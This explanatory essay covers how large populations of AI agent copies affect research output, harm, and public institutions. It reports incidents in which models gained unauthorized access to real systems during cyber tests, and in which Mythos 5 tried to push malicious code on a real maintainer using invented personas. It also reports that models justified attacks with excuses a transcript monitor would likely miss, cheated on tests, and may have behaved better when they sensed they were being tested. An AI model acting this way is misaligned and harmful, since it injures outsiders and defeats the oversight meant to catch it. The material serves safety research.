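With enough researchers, the formula with *λ* predicts progress at any speed. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. His example is a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the staff, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, because somebody has to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

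Trammell therefore adds to the usual growth model a limit on how much research effort existing tools can put to use at once. Effective research is the smaller of this limit and the research effort available. He calls these tools "parallelization technology", which includes simulators that let engineers test many designs at the same time and software that coordinates teams of agents. Once research effort reaches the limit, adding researchers achieves nothing until the tools improve.

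The effect of automating research with AI depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the standard prediction still holds, including any explosion in technology. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still comes, but it takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever. Trammell thinks an explosion is still probable. He also expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when software replaces people, because copies are much easier to coordinate than people are.

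This is a theoretical result, and Trammell has no estimate of where the ceiling is. He proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a tiny scale. Four agents in parallel raised the average best score on a programming-contest problem by 21 percent over a single agent, but brought no gain on a task called nanochat-autoresearch.

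### What experiments find when they add agents

Wang and colleagues tested up to 100 agents, all running a fairly small open model. When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, 20 of them achieved 60 to 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 achieved. When the agents worked as a single team, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks tested. Ten separate teams of ten did best on three of those four tasks, and across all 12 tasks they beat 100 agents working alone by 27 percent on average.

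The researchers explain the flattening with a formula. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* independent attempts is roughly

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The square root is about 3.0 for a hundred attempts and 5.3 for a million, so making ten thousand times as many attempts improves the best result by a little over two standard deviations. Real scores don't always follow a bell curve, and many tasks have a maximum score, but this slow logarithmic growth is a good reason to expect little from the millionth attempt at the same problem.

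*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team design. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than one agent, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

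Averaged over all the tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than a single agent. The researchers gave each team the same total number of tokens as the single agent, so they were testing whether to divide a fixed amount of thinking. A company that starts another million copies also adds the compute to run them, so the result is weaker evidence against adding copies. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of a task set. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes this threshold as a practical rule, not a universal principle. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at teamwork.

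The value of extra agents also depends on which part of the job they do. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent worked with 2 to 16 helpers to write software that imitated a program they could not see inside. Helpers that planned improved on a lone agent's results at every team size, by 3.2 percent with two helpers and 7.1 percent with sixteen. When the helpers wrote or checked code instead, having more than four brought no further gain. The planners kept learning new things about the hidden program, while the others divided the same work into smaller pieces.

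Newer models seem to coordinate better. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of the agents' code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the swarm grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes in, but mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Limits on team size measured on earlier models may already be out of date.

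### What the big mathematics projects show

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so dozens of Claude agents rewrote a known argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They took 11 days, with only occasional instructions from one researcher, and wrote 13 million lines that used 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

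The agents wrote about six billion tokens. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate implied that a human workday of programming corresponds to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the agents' output comes to between 750 and 7,500 days of human work. A human team would have needed roughly 70 to 700 people to do that in 11 days, if they could divide the work as well as the agents did. The estimate is based on a different model and different tasks, but it suggests that a few dozen copies had an effective population at least somewhat larger than their headcount, and perhaps ten or more times as large.

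In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had helped build. Their laboratory, DAPLab (2026), describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The agents used it to see which theorems still needed a proof and to find proven ones they could reuse. Prove2Me is what Trammell calls parallelization technology, and without it even dozens of agents were too many to work together effectively.

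Researchers at Anthropic also ran a much smaller project with three personal Claude subscriptions. The agents worked together only through Prove2Me, and in three days they finished a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Work like this suits large teams unusually well. The main steps are known in advance, and a long proof can be split into thousands of statements. One agent can build on a theorem that another is still proving, as long as they agree on its statement. Lean rejects a faulty proof immediately, so no person has to review each piece. Software with clear tests has some of the same advantages. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system, at a cost of $20,000.

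The swarms did worse on work that a program can't easily check, such as making a game fun. The fantasy games that Anthropic's swarms built were consistently bad, with baffling interfaces, whether the swarm had formed its own teams or had a designated chief executive. Even the Fermat project, where a program could check the proof, only tested rewriting known mathematics, not discovering more. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician with a five-year grant for the same job said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

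Large teams of agents have since also contributed to new mathematics. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI had around 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. So thousands of copies can work on one hard problem, at least where proofs can be checked. But some of those agents may have contributed nothing new, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much slower 1,000 agents would have been.

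### Research and letters

If a million copies were spread over a thousand problems instead of all working on one, they would get in each other's way much less, and their total output would be closer to the sum of what each could do alone. But only so many problems are worth a thousand researchers, and many of those need laboratories or patients, which can't be copied, so the millionth copy may well add almost nothing to research.

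Sending letters and opening accounts are different, because one letter doesn't depend on another and the sender loses nothing by duplication. A second letter making the same complaint still takes up a clerk's time, whereas a second paper announcing the same discovery is nearly worthless. The number of letters therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, until the senders run out of recipients or meet a check such as proof of identity.

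More letters don't necessarily achieve more. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

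## Does harm grow in step with the number of copies?

Unlike research, harm mostly doesn't have diminishing returns, because the victim of a second fraud loses as much as the victim of the first. So if every agent is equally dangerous and none affects the others, a thousand times as many agents do a thousand times as much harm on average. But when all the agents are copies of one model, the actual harm can be far from this average.

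### Harm from independent agents

Suppose each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of committing one harmful act in a year, and no agent's behavior depends on any other's. The expected number of harmful acts is *Np*. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

because (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is the chance that all *N* agents get through the year without one. If *p* is one in a billion, a single agent is about as safe as anyone could ask, and even a thousand of them together have only a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm. With a billion agents, the expected number of harmful acts is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. With ten billion, it is above 99.99 percent.

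For fraud, people care about the total amount, which grows in step with *N*. For the release of an engineered virus, where one instance may be a catastrophe, they care about the chance that it happens at all. That chance grows in step with *N* while it is small, and flattens out as it nears certainty.

Large numbers also weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose a model misbehaves on one task in a million, and its developer tests it on 10,000 tasks. The developer has a 1 percent chance of seeing the behavior. If customers then give the model a billion tasks, it will misbehave about 1,000 times. With 95 percent confidence, 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, so a billion tasks could still produce up to about 300,000 failures. The developer would need about three billion tests without a failure to show by direct testing, with the same confidence,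 that the rate is below one in a billion.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to appear in tests

Testers may be able to predict rare failures without running as many queries as a deployed model will receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same mismatch between safety tests, which typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, and deployed models, which process billions a day. Its method gets more information out of each query. Normally a tester sends a query, reads one reply and marks it safe or unsafe. But models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal on the first attempt might get a dangerous answer on the five-hundredth. Jones and colleagues call the share of replies that show the unwanted behavior the query's elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.002 will almost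 always look harmless in a one-reply test, but the behavior may still appear in heavy use.

Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method tries to predict how high those will go. It converts each elicitation probability *e* into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln e)$$

The next step borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. If the top of the distribution has a common shape called a Gumbel tail, the score that only one query in *n* exceeds rises in a straight line with the logarithm of *n*:

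$$\psi_n \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend it to the size of the deployment.

They tested the method mainly by asking Claude models from 2024 for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of how dangerous the single worst query would be were that close 72 percent of the time. These worst-query forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error, but a simpler method that assumed a bell curve was too low nearly three-quarters of the time. Accuracy within a factor of ten is enough to tell a behavior that will turn up once a year from one that will turn up every hour.

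Another set of experiments is closer to how companies deploy agents. The researchers had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into, say, a sales assistant or a health adviser. They measured how likely the model was under each prompt to choose a bad option, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off, in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the probability of the bad option under the worst prompt were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad option the more likely choice.

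The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase from test to deployment, and the queries in both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues think the trend could be extended to billions of queries. They may be right, but going from a thousand to a billion is a millionfold increase, and users keep finding new tasks and new ways to attack a model, so next year's queries may not resemble those in the test. Agents also take longer to test, since one run can last for hours, while a chatbot replies in seconds.

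Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe.

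Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, so someone who read 10,000 of them at random would almost certainly have found none of the four. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and the three cases in the smaller search give a rate of one in 47,000. The estimate of *p* therefore changes by a factor of about 2,500 depending on which transcripts are counted. Any value of *p* is an average over situations, and large numbers of agents can move from safe situations to dangerous ones.

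### The same average with a much worse worst year

Now suppose that the agents are not independent. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two agents' harmful acts. It is 0 if knowing that one agent did harm tells you nothing about another, and 1 if either all of them do harm or none does. The expected number of harmful acts is still *Np*, whatever *ρ* is, but the variance is

$$N p (1-p)\left[1 + (N-1)\rho\right]$$

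The part before the brackets is the variance for independent agents. The part inside the brackets accounts for each agent's resemblance to the other *N* − 1, and is the same factor that reduced a million agents' answers to the equivalent of 100 independent ones.

With a million agents and *p* at one in a thousand, we should expect 1,000 harmful acts a year. If *ρ* is 0, the standard deviation is about 32, so nearly every year will have between 900 and 1,100. Even a *ρ* of 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 10,000, which raises the standard deviation to about 3,160.

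The number of harmful acts can't go below zero, so with a standard deviation three times the mean, the yearly counts can't be spread evenly around 1,000. One pattern that fits is ten years with no harmful acts, followed by a year with 11,000. The average over those 11 years is 1,000 a year, the same as for independent agents. An inspector who estimates *p* for a single agent over the whole period gets one in a thousand for both populations, and so can't tell them apart with a per-agent comparison.

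More agents don't smooth this out. An insurer that sells 100 times as many policies on independent risks cuts its relative fluctuations tenfold. For correlated agents, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean levels off at

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho(1-p)}{p}}$$

which is about 3.2 in this example, however large *N* gets.

Incidents that would be manageable if spread out can do lasting damage if they happen together. Suppose emergency teams can contain 2,000 incidents a year, and each incident beyond that does lasting damage. If the agents are independent, the teams contain every incident, since 2,000 is more than 30 standard deviations above the yearly mean. The correlated pattern produces the same number of incidents over time, but every eleventh year 9,000 of them exceed what the teams can contain, an average of about 820 a year.

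For a fixed *p*, correlation makes harmless years more common, a benefit that warnings about shared flaws tend to leave out. Take again a billion agents with *p* at one in a billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance that any of them does harm falls from 63 percent to one in a billion, although in that event all of them do. Correlation is therefore worse for harms that society can handle until too many arrive together, but it can lower the risk when a single instance is already a catastrophe.

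### How often models make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured *ρ* for seriously harmful acts, because they are too rare to measure it. Researchers have measured it for wrong answers, mostly between different models. Copies of a single model should be at least as alike when they get the same input.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so diversity may shrink as models get better.

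The same researchers simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were random, an applicant would have a 0.3 percent chance of getting no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, and human recruiters would also agree with one another to some extent. But an audit of any one firm's model would not reveal the problem, because each firm is entitled to turn down three-quarters of its applicants.

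In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such question. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three datasets, so people share mistakes as well, though fewer. (The correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, which may flatter the humans.)

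An obvious remedy is to mix models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, checked how much this helps when two models both judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they both accept it with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The researchers inferred the judgments from the internal activity of 15 open models. The average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent for the same family. With another way of reading the activity, it was higher for different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. These models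 made so many errors that a lot of overlap was bound to happen by chance.

Rare failures are different because the second term of the formula is much larger than the first. If two models each fail once in a thousand tries, they would fail together once in a million tries if their failures were independent, but about once in 3,800 with a correlation of 0.26. Mixing developers would be more useful in this case, since joint failures fall almost in proportion to *ρ*. The remaining correlation would still make joint failures about 260 times more common than if the models failed independently.

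Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all agents fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 frontier models. On open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice questions, they almost never all failed together. So even a correct value of *ρ* isn't enough to determine how bad the worst year would be.

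All these studies gave every model the same question, but deployed agents rarely all face the same one. A million copies doing different jobs may share a flaw that only a handful ever run into. The flaw causes a correlated failure only if something triggers it in many copies at about the same time, such as an update that breaks a tool they all use or a malicious instruction on a popular web page. *ρ* therefore depends on the copies' surroundings as well as their weights, and it may stay close to zero for years and then rise suddenly.

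### A disposition shared by every copy

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity exercises had targeted real people. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The testers had left internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

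Seventeen of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long episode, so the number of actions overstates how widespread the behavior was. The number of runs is a better measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at nine of 43 runs, which is too many to attribute to one unusual copy.

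AISI's researchers then replayed the worst episode in simulation, where the model could not reach anyone (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They changed the information they gave the model, adding more and more evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 such changes. When they asked it separately, it usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

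To find out whether the episode was a fluke, they ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios with the same temptation. The models varied greatly in how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
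| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |

If a thousand people faced such a temptation, some would give in easily and others never would, and the share who gave in would be close to the human average. A thousand copies of Mythos 5 would make about 600 attempts, and a thousand copies of Mythos 5.1 about three. The copies of each model could be choosing independently, each with the same probability of making an attempt. But before release nobody knows that probability for sure, and this uncertainty makes the copies' behavior correlated, because learning that one copy made an attempt would raise the estimate for all the others.

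These percentages are a poor guide to how often customers' agents attack anyone, because the scenarios all began after several failed attempts at a hard task, the filters were off, and every scenario contained an outsider to attack. They do support the idea that a disposition belongs to a model. In a separate analysis of cheating in its cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model cheated sometimes, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It attributed much of the difference between models to how each developer had trained its model.

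The failure can also affect the monitoring meant to catch it. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on poor evidence, that its targets were part of the simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's system for monitoring transcripts would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's stated reasoning excused its actions. A monitor with that weakness would also miss attacks by other copies that gave the same excuse.

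AISI's runs were not fully separate either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and directing them to accounts and files it had created, and agents in later runs found and used them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that when agents meet on the open internet, failures appear "at population scale", where no single organization's controls can reach. Harm of this kind can grow faster than the number of copies, *N*. If any agent can influence any other, there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the opportunities for harm. If each agent can influence only a few others, the harm still grows roughly in step with *N*.

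### What identical copies make easier

A defender of agents can point out that a population of copies is in some ways easier to manage than a population of people. A developer who finds a flaw can train it out once and replace every copy, while a society has to correct a human failing one person at a time. The fall from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 suggests how much a new version can change. However, Järviniemi and colleagues caution that Anthropic's newer models also noticed more often that someone was testing their alignment, and may have behaved better for that reason.

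Repair works as a defense if the developer notices the flaw early and can reach every copy, which it can if they all run on servers it controls. If anyone can download the weights, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro, users can keep running the flawed version indefinitely. Noticing a flaw can also take months. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. Even a fast repair helps less when failures are correlated. If the harm is spread evenly over a year, a repair after one week prevents 98 percent of it, but if most of the harm comes on the day something triggers the flaw, a repair a week later is too late to prevent most of it.

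Copies are also easier to test than people, because a thousand tests of one copy count as tests of all of them, while a thousand tests of one person reveal little about other people. This works only if the tests cover the situations the copies will meet and the model behaves in tests as it does at work. Copies start with the same weights but get different instructions, tools and records of earlier work, which is why Jones and colleagues needed so many system prompts. UK AISI tested whether models would undermine safety research, and warned that some models' good results might reflect awareness of being evaluated.

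Better tests can reduce that problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that the models could not reliably tell from real deployment data. Keeping tests this realistic may be hard. In 89 percent of its runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Even a perfectly realistic test provides little information about behavior that occurs once in a million tasks, unless forecasting methods improve a good deal.

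The defender's best argument may be that training could prevent malice more reliably than upbringing does. If one person in 100,000 would murder strangers given the means, a billion people include 10,000 who would, and no society has found an upbringing that reduces that number to zero. If training can produce a model that would never do this, a billion copies of it would include no murderers. *p* for the worst crimes could then be far lower for agents than for people, and even a very large population of agents might add little to the total harm.

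That holds only if the agents also refuse to serve the 10,000. An agent that does whatever its user asks takes on the user's aims, so each of those people could have a thousand helpers with no malice of their own. The model would have to refuse them on the five-hundredth attempt as well as the first, and people would have to be kept from retraining it to comply, which is hard once its weights are public. Harm can also occur without malice. AISI attributes its incident to the agent going after people to complete the exercise. Developers and customers want agents that persist with difficult tasks.

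## Can courts and public offices handle the volume that agents produce?

A lawful complaint that an agent writes for its user harms nobody, but a clerk still has to read it. Many public bodies must deal with everything people send them. Anyone can appeal against a tax assessment, ask a ministry for its records or object to a planned road, and offices keep up mainly because few people do. An appeal usually takes an evening or two of reading rules, finding documents and writing a letter that may achieve nothing.

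### How friction limits demand

Friction is the time, effort or money that an action requires, which limits how often people take it. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes three kinds of friction in dealing with government. People have to learn that a right exists and whether they qualify. They have to fill in forms, collect documents and meet deadlines. Many also find it stressful or humiliating to explain the same problem to one official after another. An AI system can reduce all three, since it can explain the rules, write the letter and follow up.

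In the simplest model of the decision, a person files a claim if

$$pB > c$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is what success is worth and *c* is the cost of filing. Suppose a homeowner would save $200 by winning a tax appeal and has a 30 percent chance of winning. The appeal is worth $60 on average, so she won't bother if she values the evening it takes at $100. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $5, she will appeal. But so will a neighbor with a 3 percent chance, whose appeal is worth $6. Cheap writing therefore brings in good claims and bad ones together.

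Real people don't calculate this neatly, but lower friction tends to raise demand. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting municipal services that led to a 33 percent increase in reports. Some budgets depend on friction. The British government, for example, forecasts benefit spending from the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past.

The rights most exposed to overuse by agents are those limited only by the effort of using them. A rule that each person may file one tax return a year still prevents a second one when AI does the writing, but if people may send any number of information requests, of any length, only effort has kept the number down. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* describes institutions outside government that also relied on the difficulty of writing. Its first example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine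 that stopped taking stories in 2023 because people were sending in so many written by AI. The magazine later reopened to submissions, but a court can't stop accepting filings while it finds a way to handle the volume.

### Why a small increase can cause a long wait

Suppose an office can close 100 cases a day and cases arrive at random. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time between a case's arrival and its completion is

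$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where *μ* is the number of cases the office can close in a day and *λ* is the number that arrive. With 80 arrivals a day, a case takes 0.05 days on average. With 95 arrivals, it takes 0.2 days, so 19 percent more arrivals make the wait four times as long. With 99, it takes a full day. With 110, there is no stable average at all, because the backlog grows by 10 cases every day. After a year of 250 working days, 2,500 cases are waiting.

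Waits grow this steeply because an office needs spare capacity to catch up after a busy day. Real offices can work overtime or put urgent cases first, so their exact waits will differ, but waits will still rise steeply near full capacity. Many public services run near full capacity, according to Schmitz and colleagues, because their budgets are tight or the law requires them to keep overhead low.

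Longer submissions have the same effect as more submissions. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for proper review as

$$V \times L \le C$$

where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* is the time a reviewer needs for each one, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. If every case in the example took 30 percent longer, the office could close only 77 a day. The 80 daily arrivals that it used to handle easily would then produce a growing backlog.

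### Surges that officials blame on AI

Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents substantially strain a government service by sharply increasing the number or complexity of requests it receives. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, as well as systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because most chatbots can now use tools such as web search.

To find out whether AI is flooding public services with requests, researchers looked at 13 areas of government, from benefits to freedom of information, in 12 countries. A language model suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. After a first check by hand, the model searched the web for evidence on 2,210 of them, and one of the researchers decided which to keep. A case qualified only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and a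 public statement from the government or a reputable source that AI was responsible.

Only 84 cases passed, from 11 of the 12 countries. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Courts and other legal services made up the largest group, with 19 cases, followed by complaints to regulators with 10 and benefits with nine. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, reported 55 percent more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and attributed much of the rise to AI. Some letters in those cases ran to over 4,000 pages.

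Governments responded in 56 percent of the cases, mostly with small measures. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made minor changes to the service in 13. Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate and consider an acute collapse of services unlikely.

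The evidence that AI caused these surges is fairly weak. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly request figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues point out that if AI were not the cause, officials in many countries would have to be making the same mistake independently. But those officials read the same news stories about AI, so their mistakes might not be independent, and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog. The requirement that each case have a public statement also probably excluded many real cases. The sample therefore makes the problem plausible in many places, but it can't establish how common the problem is.

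The surges so far also involve little of what an autonomous agent could do. In 87 percent of cases, the surge came from AI-written text, and in almost every case people still handled the rest of the process. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents finding their own way through government websites. They may have missed some, since an official can recognize a chatbot's prose in a letter but can't tell who ticked the boxes on a form. In tests, agents can already do this kind of work about as well as people. But if people still have to submit the requests, the volume is limited by how many they are willing to send, and these surges may understate what happens when agents send them too.

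### Plaintiffs without lawyers

The best figures come from US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which a party had no lawyer and represented themselves stayed at about 11 percent for nearly two decades. It was still 11.4 percent in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025.

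| Self-represented cases | Before generative AI | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Cases filed in a year | 23,210 on average | 41,490 in fiscal 2025 |
| Docket entries in a case's first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 by mid-2025 |
| Dismissed by a judge, among cases resolved within 180 days | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled, among the same cases | about 20% | 23% |

Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was almost no increase in patent and securities cases, which need months of expert work after the first document is filed. Cases with lawyers did not become less common, so most of the new plaintiffs probably would not have hired a lawyer otherwise.

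Shah and Levy measured the courts' workload by counting entries in the docket, the court's log of every motion, reply and order in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before generative AI. Entries per case had risen by 38 percent, which means the number of cases per court had risen by about 87 percent. Entries per case also rose by 23 percent in cases where both sides had lawyers.

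Shah and Levy found that the share of self-represented cases resolved within 180 days was about the same as before the pandemic, although the queue model predicts longer waits. The courts may have had spare capacity, or judges and clerks may be spending less time on each document. An office that is short of time can keep its speed by letting quality fall. Naito cites evidence of this from patent offices, where examiners who got fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less often valid. Statistics on delay won't show whether judges are reading less carefully. Federal courts are also unlikely to get many more judges, since only Congress can create judgeships, and it last did so on a large scale in 1990.

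A second analysis, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), reached nearly the same figures. Across about 2.8 million federal filings, the share with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33 percent before the release of ChatGPT to 16.94 percent after it. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, the share had reached 22.3 percent.

It is less certain whether AI is the cause. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no comparison group, and Shah and Levy call their results descriptive. As a more direct test, they ran 1,600 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers.

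Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes the conclusion. It argues that self-represented filings began to rise in 2021, when household debt was growing. The largest jump, it argues, came in 2025, as federal agencies stopped bringing many consumer and civil rights cases and left people to sue for themselves. It also questions the reliability of AI detectors, which researchers have found can wrongly flag work by non-native English speakers.

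The worry about detectors seems overstated here, since non-native speakers also filed complaints before 2023 and the software flagged almost none from that period. The other explanations are harder to rule out. The share of self-represented cases stayed flat until 2024, which fits the spread of AI better than a gradual rise in debt, but agencies pulling back could account for part of the jump in 2025. Cohen-Sasson's figures also leave room for other causes. Since ChatGPT's release, self-represented plaintiffs have filed about 6,400 cases a quarter, up from about 4,150, so about a third of current filings are in excess of the earlier level. But in a sample of complaints from the two most affected areas of law, the share showing signs of AI drafting rose by only about 10 percentage points. Either people are using AI in ways that leave no trace, such as asking for advice before filling in a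 court form, or AI explains only part of the increase.

Even if AI caused the entire increase, it is tiny compared with what AI could produce. At 90 seconds each, one copy of a model could draft the complaints for all 41,490 of last year's self-represented cases in about six weeks. Drafting no longer limits the number of lawsuits, but each one still needs a person with a grievance who is willing to sign, and filing costs $405 unless the court waives the fee.

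### Unmet need or weak claims?

Calling the surge a flood suggests that it should stop. Georgetown Law objects that people without lawyers are using the only help they can afford, and that Shah and Levy blame them for the strain on the courts. The effort of filing a claim does a poor job of separating good claims from bad ones, because it discourages people who are poor, ill or bad at forms, whether or not the law is on their side. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments know this and keep the burden to hold down the number of claims. Wealthy people have always been able to pay someone to write for them, as Schneier on Security points out, so cheap writing partly corrects an old unfairness.

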